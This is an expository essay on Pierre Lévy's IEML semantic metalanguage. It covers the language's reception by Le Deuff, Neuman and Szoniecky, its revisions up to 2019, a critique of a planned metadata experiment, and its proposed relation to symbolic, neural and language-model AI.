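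Lévy expected critics to accuse him of excessive formalism and of Platonism, the belief that ideas exist in a fixed realm. He answers that only the addresses of ideas are fixed, and only relatively, because people can reprogram the dictionary. The ideas change as people attach feelings and experiences to them. He adds that physics made progress by describing nature within one mathematical system of coordinates, and that a science of the mind needs the same. But he also quotes Claude Lévi-Strauss, an anthropologist he admires, who thought that mapping the complete system of human ideas would take "more madness than genius".

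### IEML and the three requirements

Lévy asked for one address per concept, room for every concept without privileging any, and operations that a program can carry out. IEML meets the last requirement best, at least for its codes, which a program can compare, reverse, sort and combine by exact rules. Whether the results are informative about meanings depends on the dictionary.

The syntax ensures that each address has only one structure, but it cannot ensure that each concept has only one address. An editor can give "experiment" a single code in the dictionary, but users can also build their own expressions. One teacher might describe an experiment as doing something in order to know, and another as comparing things under different conditions. Both expressions would be valid, and the parser would not connect them, so the teachers would seem to have different concepts even though they had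 described the same one.

As for openness, IEML has more than enough room, and Lévy made a serious effort to be fair to rival philosophies by placing them side by side, without a hierarchy, in the table of nine basic concepts. "Thought" represents idealism, "space" materialism, and "truth" analytic philosophy. But a materialist thinks that the contents of the other eight cells are, in the end, also matter, and so would not accept materialism as one of nine equal points of view. A materialist can say this in IEML, but the table has already put matter on an equal footing with the rest. A layout that favored no philosophy may be impossible, in which case the requirement is too strict.

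Neither the journal paper's abstract nor the passages that Meichel copied from the preprint mention a test with users or data. The following year, Lévy completed the formal mathematical description of the language with Andrew Roczniak, an engineer whose thesis he co-supervised. In the 2011 book, Lévy still called the system "a philosophical idea" and said that using it depended on programs that would translate the Web's contents into IEML. He could have run a modest test without those programs. Psychologists often ask people to rate how similar two words are, and Lévy could have compared such ratings with the distances between his codes for a few hundred of the 2,500 entries he already had.

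## How the paper was received and what became of the program

Nobody seems to have published a test of that kind since 2010 either. Much of the later writing about IEML is by Lévy. The few other people who discussed the language tended to start from his books or the project in general, so it is hard to separate responses to the journal paper from responses to IEML. These commentators were interested and mostly polite, and the paper prompted no real debate.

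### Readers

In a brief response, the French information scientist Olivier Le Deuff called for classification methods that combine several techniques and professions, because digital sources had become so varied. He asked whether this also required new languages such as IEML, and answered "probably, but not only that". He did not discuss whether IEML would meet such a need.

Neuman's two-page review of Lévy's 2011 book, *Technology is becoming a Hypercortext* (2013), appeared in the semiotics journal *Sign Systems Studies*. The journal's readers would be good judges of whether sign, being and thing make suitable primitives, but Neuman writes that the book only justifies developing the language and does not discuss its details. This is a little unfair, since the tenth chapter explains the primitives and how they combine, though Lévy had left some of the most useful material, including his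 other measures of distance, for a second volume.

### Szoniecky's garden

Samuel Szoniecky, of Université Paris 8, took IEML further than either of them. *Le langage du Web du symbolique à l’allégorique* (Szoniecky, 2011) begins with the ancient Greek "symbol", a piece of clay that the parties to a contract broke in two. Fitting the halves together later proved that the holders had made an agreement, but not what they had agreed. Szoniecky thinks formal languages have the same limitation. A program can check that a web page follows the rules of HTML, but this check doesn't show what the page means.

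He directs this argument at the languages of the Semantic Web, but it also applies to IEML. A parser can confirm that an address is well formed, but people still have to agree on what it stands for. Szoniecky adds that they must renew this agreement every time they bring the halves together, because meanings do not last as clay does. If he is right, Lévy's comparison with meridians is too optimistic, since nobody has to renegotiate a longitude. Szoniecky also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but this supports him less, because the theorem is about what certain formal systems can prove, not whether formal languages can capture the meanings of words.

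Szoniecky's remedy is an "allegorical" language of pictures that users can manipulate. In his demonstration, a program compares two collections of bookmarks from Delicious, a site where people saved and tagged web pages. Tags from one collection fall as rain from a cloud, and tags from the other lie in the soil as compost. When a raindrop lands on a matching tag, a plant grows, and its fruits are the bookmarked pages. Szoniecky admits that an ordinary algorithm could easily compare two lists of tags. He wants users to watch the connections form and then work on them, so that the garden becomes a "cognitive mirror" of the person who tends it.

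This is close to Lévy's reflexive loop, at the scale of one or two people. But the program matches tags only if they contain the same string of characters, so rain labelled "beach" would do nothing for compost labelled "plage", the French word for beach. IEML was meant to solve this problem, and Szoniecky planned to write each allegory in OWL, a standard language for ontologies on the Web, with IEML addresses inside it to describe the concepts precisely. The plan fits Lévy's claim that IEML is compatible with the Web of data. But it was only a plan, and Szoniecky wrote that his own language still needed experimental evaluation to show whether it was useful for collective intelligence. His citation for IEML is to a French chapter that Lévy published in 2010, not to the journal paper.

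Samuel Szoniecky kept working on the subject, completing a doctorate in 2012 on a symbolic language for collective intelligence. His academic profile lists IEML, next to OWL, among the technologies he has mastered. In *The role of semantic topology in sense-making processes* (2012), Szoniecky, Hachour and Bouhai turned to metalanguages for representing knowledge. Szoniecky's *Écosystème de connaissances* (2018) devotes about ten pages to the IEML semantic sphere, soon after a section on the search for a perfect language. In *Ecosystem Modeling*, a chapter of the English edition, he sees advantages in the generality of Lévy's approach, although he is more interested in processing symbols than in expressing ideas.

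Szoniecky is not independent of the project, however. Lévy thanks him for his contributions in the acknowledgements of the 2011 book, along with the programmers of the first dictionary, parser and database. Szoniecky's work shows that another researcher could find a use for IEML in a design, but not that people outside the project would choose it.

### A larger language

Meanwhile Lévy kept changing the language. In 2015 he and Andrew Roczniak produced a new formal description, and by 2019 the language had already outgrown it. Lévy then had a Brazilian physicist, Wilson Simeoni Junior, as a volunteer to lead the mathematical work. The six primitives and the three roles survived, but Lévy now used the nested triples to build only the smallest meaningful units, which he called morphemes. Several more levels came above them:

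| Level in 2019 | How Lévy builds it | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Character | One to five morphemes | A component of a word |
| Word | One character, or several in different roles | A subject, keyword or hashtag |
| Sentence | Words in a grammatical tree | A fact, proposal or event |
| Super-sentence | Sentences in a grammatical tree | A hypothesis, theory or narrative |
| Text | A set of words, sentences and super-sentences | Any combination of these |

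The limit of five morphemes exists because human users would struggle with more. Lévy also borrowed from the linguist Igor Mel'čuk, whose "lexical functions" describe relations between words that recur across languages. One function links a noun to its usual intensifier, such as "rain" to "heavy". Lévy built such functions into IEML's structure and hoped that linguists of Mel'čuk's school might use the language as a pivot between their dictionaries.

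These changes address a weakness of using tags alone. With tags, the teachers in Lyon can say that a report is about self-sufficiency, but not that the garden made the school less dependent on its supplier. A community that wants to observe its own thinking presumably needs to see its claims as well as its topics.

In 2022 INTLEKT described IEML as having the expressive power of a natural language, including "complex recursive sentences". This raises the question of whether IEML is still a regular language, as Lévy announced in 2010. As with the layers, a limit on the depth of nesting would keep it regular but would also limit the recursion. Such a limit would matter little in practice, since nobody needs a sentence nested a thousand levels deep, but regularity was one of the few definite technical commitments in the 2010 paper's abstract.

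Frequent redesign causes more trouble in a coordinate system than in most software. A library that had coded its catalog in the IEML of 2010 would probably have had to convert it at least once by 2019. Lévy kept the later dictionary in a Git database, which records every version of a file, so people could at least trace the changes. The dictionary stayed small, which is an advantage if users can build everything else from it. It had more than 2,500 entries in 2008, and Lévy's 2023 article on semantic computing describes one of about 3,000 words. The two figures do not count quite the same thing, but they suggest that Lévy put more effort into revising the language than into enlarging its vocabulary.

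### Software and users

In 2016 Lévy announced that he had found programmers to build a demonstration of the semantic sphere that summer and autumn, and told readers they no longer needed to contact him about it. Version 0 of the tools worked in French and English and had a dictionary, a library of tags and an interface for other programs. Lévy intended it for people who curate content, for example in knowledge management or marketing, and promised them semantic search and a display of the relations between their data.

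In 2019, nine years after the paper, IEML still had no sentence editor, and Lévy thought it might take another year or two. An editor for morphemes and words was due that autumn. He believed the first multi-user application should be for developing the language itself. Its first users would be the editors of *Sens Public*, a French-language scholarly journal, and members of an IEML seminar at the University of Montréal. Lévy was still looking for a first community to test IEML on the community's own material.

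In a paper on what he calls "deep meaning", Lévy proposes a public communication service as an alternative to platforms such as Google and Facebook. He wants it to be open and transparent, but thinks collective intelligence can reach a new stage only through a technical innovation, IEML. The 2019 agenda describes the service in more detail, as a social medium for knowledge and skills that would be as simple as Twitter and leave users in control of their data. Museums, schools and employment agencies might use it, and people could find each other through what they know, much as in the knowledge trees of 1992.

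A new platform would avoid one problem with the original argument, which is that a common code cannot give access to another company's databases. But it would have to attract people who already use existing platforms, and Lévy had not yet persuaded a single journal to depend on IEML. On INTLEKT's site, he later proposed IEML for the digital humanities in May 2022 and for medical communication in February 2023. No community appears to have adopted it for everyday work.

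### The experiment planned in 2019

The most valuable part of the 2019 agenda is a plan to test IEML, which Louis van Beurden, a software engineer, intended to carry out for a doctorate. The hypothesis, as Lévy states it, is that a system of descriptive metadata works better in IEML than in a natural language. The test would use two sets of descriptions of all the articles in *Sens Public*. The first would consist of the existing keywords, summaries and headings from RAMEAU, the subject vocabulary of French libraries. The researchers would translate these into IEML to produce the second.

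The researchers would run the same programs on both versions. One program counts how often keywords occur together. Another uses TF-IDF, a standard formula that gives a word more weight in a document if it is frequent there and rare elsewhere. A third groups articles using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers derived from the contexts in which it appears. The researchers would compare the resulting networks of articles, then see how well people performed a task with each version. Lévy had not yet chosen the task.

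This would have been a great improvement on arguing from analogies, but the design has flaws. If the researchers replace every keyword with exactly one code, the first two programs will produce the same results as before, because they only count tokens. The results will change if the translators merge synonyms or separate the two senses of *expérience*, but they could do that with any set of codes, including arbitrary numbers. A better design would add a third set of descriptions that makes the same distinctions as the IEML version but uses meaningless codes. Only an advantage over that set, found with programs that use the parts of IEML addresses, would show that the structure of the addresses matters.

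Lévy also writes that the researchers could repeat the experiment with minor modifications "until satisfactory results are achieved". Engineers normally improve a tool this way, but it makes for a biased test, since almost any system will eventually win if its designers can keep adjusting it. To avoid this bias, the researchers would need to set aside some articles for a final comparison and run it only once.

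The plan's second purpose was to find out whether a motivated community could learn to categorize its own data in IEML. That result would have been informative even if the programs had shown no difference. Neither result seems to have been published.

### A bridge between two kinds of AI

From 2021 Lévy increasingly presented IEML as a contribution to artificial intelligence. He considers symbolic AI, which works with explicit concepts and rules, good at modelling concepts and automatic reasoning, and neural AI, which learns from examples, good at automatic categorization. He thinks it would be desirable to combine them, but that the resulting models would still be isolated from each other and could not easily accumulate and exchange knowledge. Humans solve this problem with language, so he proposes that AI should adopt a computable model of human language in which every expression has one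 meaning.

In the school gardens example, a neural network might read the canteen report and assign it an IEML address for growing one's own food. A symbolic program would then recognize the parts of the address, apply a rule about schools that produce food, and pass its conclusion to a system in Lyon, which could interpret the address without a separate mapping. Lévy also expects IEML labels to make machine learning easier. They could do so if a network learned something about a rare category from common ones whose codes share its parts. In 2019 he had treated this as a hypothesis for a later experiment.

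The comparison with human language is a good reason for AI systems to share a language, but not for that language to be unambiguous. People accumulate and exchange knowledge through shared languages that are full of ambiguity, and they use context to deal with it. Language models already share English and French with each other and with their users.

Lévy's account of individual minds raises a similar difficulty. INTLEKT's *artificial intelligence at the service of collective intelligence* (2023) explains that human intelligence is reflexive because people represent their experience in symbols, above all in language, and use symbolic thought to control it. Individuals internalize these symbols from society. This helps explain why Lévy thinks a group would also need symbols to observe itself. But if ordinary language is enough to make one person reflexive, it may be enough for a group too,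 provided that programs can process what thousands of people write, which they could not do well when Lévy began.

In *Calculer la sémantique avec le langage IEML* (2023), Lévy explains the language's purpose more precisely. He distinguishes linguistic semantics from referential semantics, which relates expressions to things in the world, and from pragmatics, which concerns what people do with expressions. He argues that linguistic semantics is not yet fully formalized, and offers IEML as a uniform way to represent it. On this account, IEML can define what an address means within the language, but it can't determine whether someone has assigned the right address to a document.

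### Language models and the common code

Language models now offer a direct alternative to Lévy's scheme, without anyone having to learn a code, build a dictionary or map one vocabulary to another. The teachers could give a model the three reports with both sets of tags and ask how the groups differ. Using the reports as context, the model can interpret *expérience* as "experiment" in one place and "experience" in the other. It can explain in English for Bristol and in French for Lyon that one group sees the canteen garden as a source of food and the other as a way to become independent. It can also summarize the pattern across hundreds of reports.

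Lévy answered an early version of this point when GPT-3 was new. He wrote that despite the success of machine translation and text generation, computers "don't really understand the meaning of the texts they read or write." Language models have improved a great deal since then, and even if he is right about understanding, the objection does not settle much, because a parser does not understand IEML either. The teachers need a reliable comparison, whether or not the program producing it understands gardens.

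Lévy's better argument is that symbolic models represent knowledge openly, so people can inspect it and ask for an explanation, though he accepts that neural models are useful for managing knowledge. If an IEML program reports that "self-sufficiency" is close to "food", a teacher can look up which parts the codes share and dispute the dictionary entry. The same codes, dictionary and rules will also give the same result next year, whereas a language model may answer differently after an update. The reasons a language model gives may also not be the ones that produced its answer.

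This is an advantage when the stakes are high or the groups do not trust each other. A town divided over a new road would have good reason to want a map of its debate that both sides could check. But an ordinary ontology with clear definitions could also provide transparency and consistency, and many organizations already have one. IEML offers more only if the relations it computes between concepts are informative, which the 2019 experiment could have helped to show. A new version of that experiment should also include a language model working directly from the articles.

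The two approaches could be combined. The labor of coding was always one of the main obstacles to IEML, and in 2019 Lévy already hoped to automate it with deep learning. A current language model could propose an address for every report, and people could check a sample. This seems the most promising use left for IEML, although it weakens the case for transparency, because people could inspect the code but not fully see why the model assigned it. A model that can assign the right code can also already distinguish the meanings that the code was meant to separate.

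Lévy had planned to use word embeddings to find anomalies in the coding, such as similar IEML addresses attached to very different texts. This is sensible quality control, but it also means that he trusted statistical methods enough to use them to correct the work of the people who assign the codes.

Elsewhere, Lévy urges readers not to think about AI models in isolation. He describes a circuit in which people create information, the information becomes data, the data train models, and the models help people create more information. In this way, AI mobilizes the collective intelligence that people have stored in digital memory. The description is plausible, but the circuit can run without anyone examining how the group thinks, so it is not reflexive in itself.

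Lévy has also returned to the question of which concepts deserve a place. Écritures numériques' *Reflection on Concepts in the Human Sciences* (2026) announced three lectures by him for March and April of that year, on how to tell good concepts from bad ones. The lectures were to start from the idea that concepts are intellectual tools, not fixed realities, and to consider William of Ockham's advice to keep their number small.
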